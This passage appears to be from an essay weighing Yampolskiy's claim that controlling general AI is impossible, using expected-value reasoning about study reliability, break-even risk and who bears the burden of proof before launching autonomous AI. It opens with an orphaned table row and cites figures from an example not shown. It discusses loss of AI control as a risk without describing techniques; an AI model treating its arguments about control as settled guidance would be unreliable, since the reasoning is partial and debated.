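| 100% | 0% | 35 |

A single study that is right 90% of the time has no value here, because even a favourable result would leave the risk above 1% and people would still forgo AI. Several independent studies could be very valuable if they agreed, since together they would be more reliable than any one of them.

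In this example, a proof that control is impossible would not change the decision, because people were already going to forgo AI. The proof would be far more valuable if they were going to build AI regardless. A perfect study that changed their minds would then be worth 2,970 points, but 2,935 of those come from not building, which the 30% doubt already justified.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy's rule is that researchers should check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in it. This is sensible when somebody proposes an algorithm for a task that may be undecidable, but it is too strict for research in general. As with flying machines, the best evidence that control is possible might come from working examples, starting with weak systems. Researchers could not collect that evidence if they had to prove solvability first.

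The rule is much more reasonable for building an autonomous general AI than for studying how to control one. A failed research project loses its funders' money but may still teach the researchers something, while a failed launch may do irreversible harm. People who want to launch such a system should therefore have to show that the risk is below the break-even level and that delaying further would do more harm than good. Strong evidence could be enough. Requiring a proof of complete safety would set the acceptable risk at zero, which follows from the formula only if the loss is infinite or the benefit is zero.

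People who claim that control is impossible need to prove it only if they want others to treat the question as closed. A 30% chance that they are right may be enough to justify waiting. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's view that the control problem is probably solvable, but that people may not get around to solving it in time. If Yudkowsky is right, the main benefit of a delay would be more time to work on the problem.
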